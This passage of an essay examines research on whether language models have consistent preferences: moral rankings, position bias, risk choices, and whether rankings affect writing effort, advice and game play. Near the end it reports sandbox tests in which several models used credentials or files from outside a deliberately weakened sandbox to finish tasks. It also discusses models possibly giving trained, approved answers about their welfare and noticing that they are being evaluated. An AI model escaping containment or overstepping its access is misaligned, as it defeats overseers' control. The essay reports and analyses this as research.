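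The factual tasks also show that choices can be orderly without reflecting a preference. Gemma 4 31B's answers about city populations fit a single ranking quite well, but that hardly suggests that it prefers large cities, since it was asked about size. A model that ranks jokes or pedestrians consistently might likewise be estimating what most people would say.

### Seven moral principles, shown both ways round

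Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The models read short stories in which someone violates one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or not causing physical harm, and had to pick the worse of two violations. The stories came in six blocks of decreasing severity, and each block appeared in two orders, which made 12 choice sets for each model and 60 in all.

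The researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer as its first piece of text, so they didn't need to ask any question repeatedly. This method avoids sampling error, but it captures the model's choice before any written reasoning, and a model that reasons first may choose differently.

The model's majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles in 36 of the 60 sets. The model followed such a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings could account for the choices in only 13 sets.

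Thirty-six out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. Seven principles form 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible patterns of majority choices. Only 5,040 of them match a ranking, so a model that chose at random would pass about once in 400 sets.

However, swapping the order of the two stories in each question changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one block, Grok ranked physical harm as worst with the stories in one order and as second least bad with them in the other, and nearly the whole ranking reversed.

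Position bias can look like a ranking. Suppose a researcher lists the principles and, in every question, puts the story for the higher-listed principle first. A model that always picks the first story will reproduce the list, with no circles. If the researcher then swaps every pair, the same model will produce the list in reverse. A strong bias of this sort would lead to a near-reversal like Grok's. Choices that pass the transitivity test in one order may therefore contain no moral ranking.

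### An order made by averaging

Researchers usually deal with position bias by averaging over both orders. Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. After averaging, four of the five models satisfied both the single-ranking test and the mixture test, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people do. But Gemini had failed the mixture test in all 12 of its sets, and for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in their separate sets.

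A small example shows how averaging can create an order:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 30% | circle |
| Second set | 30% | 30% | 90% | reverse circle |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% | ranking A, B, C |

Neither set contains the ranking ABC, and no mixture of orderings could produce either set. The average satisfies every transitivity condition described so far.

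How much this matters depends on what the researcher averages over. The six severity blocks contain different stories, so a model could reasonably rank disloyalty differently from one block to the next, and its average ranking would not describe any judgement it actually made. Mazeika and colleagues averaged only over the two orders in which each pair of outcomes was presented, and that order should not affect the ranking. Their averaging is easier to justify, but it still discards the evidence that a model's answer depended on the order.

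### Why the studies disagree about mixtures

Chawla and colleagues recommend describing a model's choices as a mixture of rankings, but Wasson and colleagues found that a mixture accounted for far fewer of their choice sets than a single ranking did. Most of this conflict comes from differences between their tests.

A model could choose like the professor who picked A over B and B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time. It would pass Wasson's test for a single ranking, which allows the model to depart from the ranking on each pair as long as it does so less than half the time. It would fail Chawla's test for a single scale and Wasson's test for a mixture, because both require it to pick A over C more than 70% of the time. The two papers would therefore describe the same answers in opposite ways.

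The two studies also treat noise differently. Chawla's mixtures include random noise within each ranking, but they are no more permissive than Wasson's, because Bradley–Terry noise and coin flips are both equivalent to drawing a whole ranking at random. Every mixture that Chawla and colleagues could fit therefore also passes Wasson's mixture test, and none could exactly match the 47 choice sets that failed it. Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture predicts better than a single scale, which it can do even when the mixture model is wrong.

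The third difference is that Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled from four wordings and two orders, whereas Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. After averaging, mixtures also fitted four of the five models in Wasson's study. So a mixture often describes pooled answers well, but it is still unclear whether one exists within a single wording and order. If each ranking in the mixture belongs to a particular wording, the model is more like a person whose preference changes with the question than like the professor whose favourite meeting place changes with the day.

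The studies also tested different models. Chawla's seven are fairly small (the largest has about 35 billion adjustable weights), and Mazeika and colleagues found more circles in smaller models. Wasson's include more capable systems, and GPT-5.2 was the most consistent of them. But greater capability had not removed the inconsistency, since even GPT-5.2 kept the same ranking or violations in only three of its six severity blocks when the order changed.

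### Choosing investments and hotel rooms

Models look most orderly when the options are described by a few numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between assets described by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were fully or almost fully transitive. The models also avoided assets with both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative, and their choices changed smoothly as the numbers changed. All twelve were risk-averse, to different degrees.

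Choices between assets are easier to make consistently than moral ones. A model that scores assets by any fixed formula for return and risk will never prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. There is no obvious formula for comparing disloyalty with physical harm.

For open models, Buchanan and Foster could read the numbers behind each choice. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a raw score, called a logit. If u_A and u_B are the logits for the answers A and B, then

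P(A) / P(B) = e^((u_A − u_B)/τ),

where τ, the temperature, is a setting that controls how random the output is. They prove that this rule is equivalent to adding independent random noise to each logit and picking the highest total. So within any single prompt, a model behaves as if it had a utility for each answer. This follows from how the program works and would be true of a model that wrote gibberish, so it isn't evidence of a preference. That requires the scores to stay the same when only irrelevant features of the prompt change.

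The models did worse on tests that changed the menu. Moving an asset to another position could change its score, and adding a third asset that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model favoured one over the other. Buchanan and Foster report that the order of the assets stayed relatively stable while the strength of preference did not, and that the changes in strength affected choices only when a model was close to indifferent.

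Suppose the first position adds 1 to an asset's logit, and the temperature is 1. An asset that leads by 4 on its merits wins 99% of the time when listed first and 95% when listed second. An asset that leads by only 0.5 wins 82% of the time when listed first but 38% when listed second. A test will therefore show a stable order if most of its comparisons are one-sided, but widespread position effects if most are close. This may explain much of the contrast between Mazeika's results and Wasson's.

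Buchanan and Foster's "completeness index" has a misleading name. It is the total probability that the model assigns to the answers on the menu, so a model that answers A 60% of the time, B 39% and something else 1% has an index of 0.99. A high index means only that the model follows the instruction to pick a listed option. Ines would get a perfect score by always signing one of the contracts in front of her, even if she had failed to rank them.

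Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model toward several target levels of risk aversion, and its choices after training closely matched those targets. A developer can therefore deliberately train a model to make orderly choices. This result doesn't show whether the model would still choose that way outside the portfolio task.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) made 240 pairs of hotel rooms that differed in view, floor, price and four other features, and had language models choose between the rooms in each pair for a user. They fitted the choices with a formula that gives each feature a score and adds the scores. If a harbour view raises a room's score as much as adding HK$300 to the price lowers it, the model is in effect willing to pay HK$300 for the view.

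The formula gave sensible prices for GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though they were generally higher than those hotel guests had given in an earlier study. The prices rose when the researchers described the user as a business traveller whose company was paying, and fell when they described a student on a budget. These shifts don't show inconsistency, since a good assistant should spend a student's money more carefully, but they suggest that the prices partly reflect what the model infers about the user rather than a preference of its own.

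Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models but left them out of the results. The formula fitted these models badly, they tended to pick the first room regardless of its features, and some of the estimates implied that they preferred higher prices. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of prices, but we can't judge how common orderly choices are from the three remaining models.

### Gaps in preferences the model is given

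A model that acts for Ines needs to detect what she hasn't ranked. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B. They gave the models a person's stated preferences and asked questions, only some of which could be answered from those preferences.

Suppose Ines has said only that she prefers the sweetened north branch offer to the original one, the original offer to the warehouse, and the orchestra to the warehouse. It follows that she prefers the sweetened offer to the warehouse, because she prefers it to the original offer, which she prefers to the warehouse. But we can't infer from these statements how she ranks the orchestra against either branch offer, so a model asked about that should say that the answer is unknown.

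All four models did much worse on questions without an answer, and in several settings they almost never recognised one. On questions like the one about the orchestra, Claude and Gemini tended to commit to an answer anyway, sometimes using makeshift rules such as counting how many options each item beats. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake. They often stopped looking for a chain too early and declared two options unranked when the person's statements did rank them.

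The models also had to compare bundles of items when given only the person's ranking of single items. If neither bundle is better item by item, the person's preference between them is unknown. All four models nearly always favoured the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. Their answers seldom identified this as an assumption.

Hosseini and colleagues then added "there is not enough information to decide" as a possible answer, which helped on some tasks. On questions about chains, the new option made Gemini better at recognizing when information was missing, but also led Claude to choose it even when the person's statements were enough to decide.

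### A test for gaps in the model's own preferences

These results concern preferences that the researchers supplied. A researcher could look for gaps in a model's own preferences with a small-improvement test, as Cettolin and Riedl in effect did with people. None of the experiments on models described above included such a test.

The researcher could start with the car and the $3,000. She first confirms that GPT-4o chooses each equally often, averaged over both orders of presentation. She then checks that a small raise affects its choices. Suppose it chooses $3,100 over $3,000 in 95% of cases. Finally, she offers it a choice between $3,100 and the car.

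If the car and $3,000 have equal value to the model on a single scale with equal noise, it should choose $3,100 over the car at least 95% of the time. If the model has no ranking of the two, adding $100 may leave its choices as evenly split as before. The researcher should compare probabilities, not just the most frequent answers, because a bias towards the letter A could hide the effect of a small increase in the money.

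An even split after the raise could also occur without a gap, because the comparison with the car might be noisier than the comparison between two sums of money, as Mazeika's model allows. To check, she could increase the sum in steps of $100. If the cause is ordinary noise, the probability of choosing the money should climb steadily from the first step, whereas a gap could keep it near one half over a range of sums until the money is clearly better.

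A mixture of rankings could produce the same flat stretch. If half of the model's rankings put the car at $1,500 and the other half put it at $6,000, the model will choose the car half the time at every sum in between. The researcher could look for this by asking about several sums in one conversation, since a model that uses one ranking throughout should switch from the car to the money only once. But the model can see its earlier answers and may simply make its later ones consistent with them.

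She could also add two more answers, "equally good" and "I can't rank these", much as Nielsen and Rigotti did. A model would first have to call identical options equally good, as their participants nearly always did. The mistakes that Hosseini and colleagues found suggest that it might say "I can't rank these" too rarely or too often. That answer would be more credible if the model gave it for the car at the same sums where the extra $100 made no difference.

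## Whether models act on the outcomes they rank highly

When GPT-5.4 mini has to choose, it ranks saving 60 giant pandas far above saving one cockroach. That ranking may not influence anything else the model does. On Stalnaker's account, a preference has to guide action, and picking an option from a list is only one kind of action. In 2026, several groups checked whether a model's rankings also affect how well it writes, what advice it gives and how it plays games.

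### Writing essays for pandas

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used outcomes as prizes. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted scores to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. Some outcomes were political policies, and others were the saving of a given number of people of a particular religion or country, or of animals of a particular species. The scores predicted 94% of held-out choices on average, and saving more members of the same group almost always scored higher.

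Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. For example, it might write an essay in favor of replacing street parking with bike lanes, once with the prize money going to save the pandas and once with it going to save the cockroach.

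Three other language models judged each pair of texts in both orders, without seeing the prizes. They compared 8,400 pairs and called more than half of them ties. Among the rest, the text written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

This result would mean little if the models couldn't write any better or the judges couldn't tell when they did. Zhou and Ackerman therefore tried three other changes to the prompt. One added an exhortation to "use the maximum care and effort available". Another called the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". The last attached a harmful prize, such as research into biological weapons that target ethnic groups, and compared the results with a contest that had no prize. The table shows how often the text in the first column won, leaving out ties:

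| Text written with | Compared with | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high-ranked prize | low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| exhortation | no exhortation | 76.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "world-class" | "skilled" | 61.2% | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| harmful prize | no prize | 40.5% | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

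Exhortation clearly improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while high-ranked prizes clearly improved it in none. Exhortation also made incident reports 66 words longer on average, compared with less than 2 words for a high-ranked prize.

Finding no effect in any of the 28 combinations is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination had about 138 pairs without a tie, and after correction for running 28 tests, it needed a win rate of roughly 64% to count as an effect. The tests could easily have missed a modest effect in one model. The overall figure is more convincing because its confidence interval rules out an average advantage of more than about 4 percentage points, compared with 27 for exhortation.

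### Why the prizes may have failed

A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, objected that the models may not have believed the sponsor was real. The reply in the comments was that harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. Also, when the models reasoned in writing before they answered, they rarely expressed suspicion and much more often seemed to take the contest at face value.

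The point about harmful prizes is not decisive, because a mention of biological weapons might disrupt a model's writing even if the model takes the contest to be fictional. Some harmful prompts also led to outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman filtered these out, but some of the weak texts that remained may have been partial refusals. The written reasoning is better evidence, though a model may not write down its doubts.

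Disbelief would be a bigger problem with newer models. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced systems because of the cost. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated.

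The models had room to improve on the four writing tasks, so a lack of room cannot explain why high-ranked prizes did not lead to better texts. In the exhortation test, both prompts promised money for a children's hospital, but only one added exhortation. The texts written with exhortation easily beat those written without it. Texts written for high-ranked prizes did no better than the same hospital texts written without exhortation, winning 48.6% of the time. On standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, the models do seem to have been doing their best already. Exhortation did not raise their scores, so a prize could hardly have raised them either.

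Models that prefer some outcomes may still put a fixed amount of effort into any task unless someone tells them to change it. A translator who cares about pandas might translate every passage equally carefully, because she takes pride in her work or wants to win the contest anyway. Nobody has run the same contest with people, so we don't know how much better they would write for pandas than for a cockroach. Urging the models to try harder improved their writing, which shows that they could write better. But urging is an instruction, and developers train models to follow instructions, so the improvement doesn't show that the models wanted anything.

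Zhou and Ackerman favour the explanation that the rankings don't motivate the models at all. Two further results support this explanation. A larger gap in score between the two prizes did not reliably increase the advantage of the higher-ranked one, and the models wrote no better when the prize was saving 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

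The one exception was the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps in score, where the text for the higher-ranked prize won 57.3% of the time. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* explains that this came entirely from the political policies, and that the models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked low. They did not write better for high-ranked policies than for unspecified outcomes. These models may therefore hold back when a prize resembles something their developers trained them to avoid, without trying harder for anything they rank highly. But the 57.3% result came from one group out of ten, so it could be due to chance.

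The experiment suggests that these rankings probably have little influence on how well the seven models write. It gives less support to the post's suggestion that we should assume models lack desires until someone shows otherwise, because a preference could affect things other than writing quality. For example, a model that could fund the pandas directly by pressing a button might do so every time.

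### Advice and refusals

Other behaviour does seem to follow the rankings. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues earlier in 2026 found that models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

A model that picks pandas over cockroaches in the original test is answering nearly the same question when a donor asks which charity to support, so the same habit of answering could produce both replies.

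A refusal is a more substantial action, because it leaves a user without help. But developers train models directly on what to refuse, and the same training may teach them to rank the outcomes of those requests low. Rankings and refusals would then agree even if neither influences the other. Refusal rates also differ between models from the same company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, when tested as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated.

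These findings matter for safety even if the rankings don't motivate the models. The models in the essay experiment valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* concludes that such preferences are "likely not a safety concern" because the models don't work harder to satisfy them. But a model could give biased advice about where to send aid without working harder, and the rankings do appear to affect advice about donations.

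### Fair when asked, selfish in games

A model's actions may also follow a ranking that differs from the one it gives when asked. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in two settings. The first was 15 sets of simple choices, such as how to split money with someone else or how much to give up for the environment. Economists and psychologists had designed most of these sets for people. The second was three games of up to five rounds, played with a scripted partner whose strategy the models knew.

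In the first game, each token a player contributes lowers that player's own earnings but raises the pair's total. In the second, both players risk losing money unless their combined contributions reach a threshold. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. Each game also has environmental effects, which the prompt states as a number.

Abels and colleagues described the models' preferences in both settings with one formula. Leaving out a constant factor, the utility of an outcome is

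U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e measure how much the model cares about money, equality and the environment, and a is the partner's share of the weight on money. Suppose a model cares only about money and can choose between 12 tokens for itself with 8 for its partner, and 15 for itself with 3 for its partner. If a is 0.5, the first option wins by 10 to 9. If a is 0, the second wins by 15 to 12.

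Choices also depend on skill, so a small contribution could come from selfishness or from poor planning. The researchers estimated selfishness and skill together, allowing for models that look only one round ahead, discount later rounds, repeat their last move or sometimes choose at random.

When the models had no instructions about what to value, *a* was about 0.5 for all three models in the simple choices and close to 0 in every game. The weight on the environment was also high in the simple choices and much lower in the games. Poor planning can't explain the whole difference, because the difference remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for. In all three games, every model earned more for itself than its simple choices predicted.

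The models' choices were much more consistent from one game to another than between the games and the simple choices. In another part of the study, the researchers gave the models 24 descriptions of what to value, such as caring only about the environment. The weights on money and the environment estimated from one game were generally closer to those from another game than the weights from the simple choices were. A formula fitted to one game also predicted choices in the others fairly well.

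This suggests that the models' behaviour in games follows something stable, but part of that stability came from the instructions. The effect of the instructions also varied between games. Models told to care only about the environment gave it an average weight of 0.99 in the game about avoiding a collective loss, but 0.42 in the game about a shared resource.

The models' selfishness when they had no instructions is harder to interpret. It could be a preference that didn't show up in the simple choices, or it could be a role, since texts about economic games usually describe players who try to earn as much as they can. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so they couldn't check whether the models would stay selfish if the same game were described as a neighbourly arrangement for sharing a well.

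### Copying what people chose

Imitation could explain how a model acquires a ranking that it doesn't act on. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told ChatGPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that one Tenit was worth exactly one Tana. They then told the models several facts about people's preferences, such as that people would rather have 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas, and asked the models for their own preferences.

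The models chose between a fair lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a guaranteed sum in one of the currencies. They took the guaranteed sum more often when it was in the currency that people liked. They followed people's taste in this way in 37.5% of runs when the sum was 10, the same as the lottery paid, and in 17% when it was 5, even though this halved their payout.

In a second version, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show which currency people like better, because anyone who values the two currencies equally would take the larger amount. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In its written answers, ChatGPT-4o always inferred that people preferred Tenits.

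The models also copied attitudes to risk. They turned down more bets after reading about an invented experiment in which people disliked losses than after reading about one in which people sought gains. Whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583 made almost no difference.

Abstracts of real research papers had a similar effect. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured loss aversion on a scale where 1 means losses and gains count equally and 2 means losses count double. ChatGPT-4o scored 1.09 when it was given no abstract. It scored 1.79 after reading an abstract that put the human average at 1.96, and 1.04 after reading one that put it at 1.07. But this part of the study is weaker evidence of imitation, because the prompt told the model to answer using only the information in the abstract. A model that treated the question as a reading comprehension test would have given the same answers.

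The two models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they copied only from text in the prompt. A model's training text contains far more reports of what people like, so training could plausibly have a similar effect. If so, a model may rank pandas above cockroaches because people do. That preference could still be the model's own. But the currency experiments show that a few sentences about other people can lead a model to state a preference, and we wouldn't expect such a preference to have much effect on what the model does elsewhere.

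### Choices as evidence of welfare

Some researchers look for preferences in models because satisfying those preferences might be good for the models. They can ask a model how it feels about its tasks, and can also let it choose between tasks to see whether its choices match its answers. In a stricter test, they can make the model give up something to do the task it favours, for example by offering the user more help if the model takes the task it reported disliking.

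A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* cited another paper, which has a section titled "Motivation Self-Reports Align With Choice", as evidence of preferences that drive behaviour. The reply was that when a model reports how much it likes a task, it may in effect be predicting how well it will do. If so, a model that picks tasks it is good at would appear to be picking tasks it enjoys. Researchers could separate the two explanations by offering tasks that the model does equally well but reports liking to different degrees.

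A harder problem is that developers may have trained the model on questions about its preferences. A developer might reward the model for sounding content and for saying that it enjoys helping people and dislikes harmful requests. If the developer also rewards it for taking on helpful tasks and turning down harmful ones, its choices will match its answers. The model would then pass a test that compares the two, even if it has no preference and has only learned to give those answers and make those choices.

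In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 has learned to give approved answers about itself. He thinks it answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them, though he acknowledges that nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly what happened. In a later post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he says that Anthropic's welfare assessment of its newest model "contained few surprises". We would expect few surprises if the model had settled preferences, but also if it had learned which answers Anthropic approves of.

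A model's answers about welfare can also change with what it has just read. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name put the chance that its interests matter morally at 41%. After it read a draft of its own system card and other internal documents, its estimate fell to between 15% and 35%. This estimate is an opinion, not a preference, and changing one's mind after reading relevant documents can be reasonable. Mowshowitz suspects that the choice of documents pushed the model towards a lower number.

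A trained preference can still be real, but it matters how far it extends beyond the trained responses. If a developer has trained a model to say that it likes helping students, researchers could check whether it also picks such tasks when they look unfamiliar, gives up something else to get them, and still picks them when nobody has mentioned welfare. A model that had learned only the approved answers would probably fail some of these checks.

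### Changing the model from the inside

Experiments on a model's internal states could distinguish between some of these explanations. The reader who doubted that the models believed in the sponsor proposed such experiments for the essay contest. A researcher could train a probe to distinguish prompts about real arrangements from prompts about openly fictional ones, then apply it to the contest prompts. If the model's activations resembled those for the fictional prompts, disbelief would become a much better explanation of the result.

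She could also look for an internal state that tracks how highly the model ranks the prize, and strengthen or weaken it without changing the prompt. If the state causes a preference, changing it should affect the quality of the model's essays as well as its choices and its advice to donors.

The change would have to leave the model's general writing ability intact, since damaging it could also make the essays worse. Strengthening a state that represents pandas might only make the model mention pandas more, as happened with the Golden Gate Bridge. To avoid this, she could use a state that tracks how highly the model ranks many kinds of outcome, including policies and human lives, and test it on outcomes she hadn't used to find it.

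### Finishing the task

Agents built on language models can work towards a goal for a long time and find ways around obstacles. Anthropic tested this in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, which is a closed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. In most of the scenarios, the model could complete its task only by escaping. Help Net Security reports how often the models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

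| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A model that does this uses what it learns about its surroundings to reach a goal, so the goal and its beliefs together guide its actions. The models in the essay contest did not clearly pass this test for pandas. But the goal came from the task the researchers assigned, and the model would presumably have worked just as hard at the opposite task. We therefore can't infer from its persistence which outcome it would prefer without an assigned task.

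A standing preference over outcomes would affect an agent's choices across different assignments. An agent that preferred to preserve a forest might route a road around it even when a user had asked only for the cheapest route. The extra cost would measure how strong the preference was.

The essay contest with harmful prizes came closest to such a test. The models were asked to write the best entry, but they wrote worse ones when winning would fund something harmful. If partial refusals don't explain this, the models gave up some success at the task because of what winning would fund. Their aversion to such outcomes can be a standing preference even though their developers probably trained them to have it.

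An agent might also have a standing preference for completing whatever task it receives, which would explain its persistence across very different assignments. In the scenarios where Mythos 5 reached outside the sandbox, it acted as if finishing the task mattered more than staying within its limits. Mythos 5.2 rarely acted this way, so if such a preference exists, developers can apparently change how it ranks against other things. An agent with this preference could do serious damage while pursuing a user's goal, even if it had no ranking of its own between the wood and the road.
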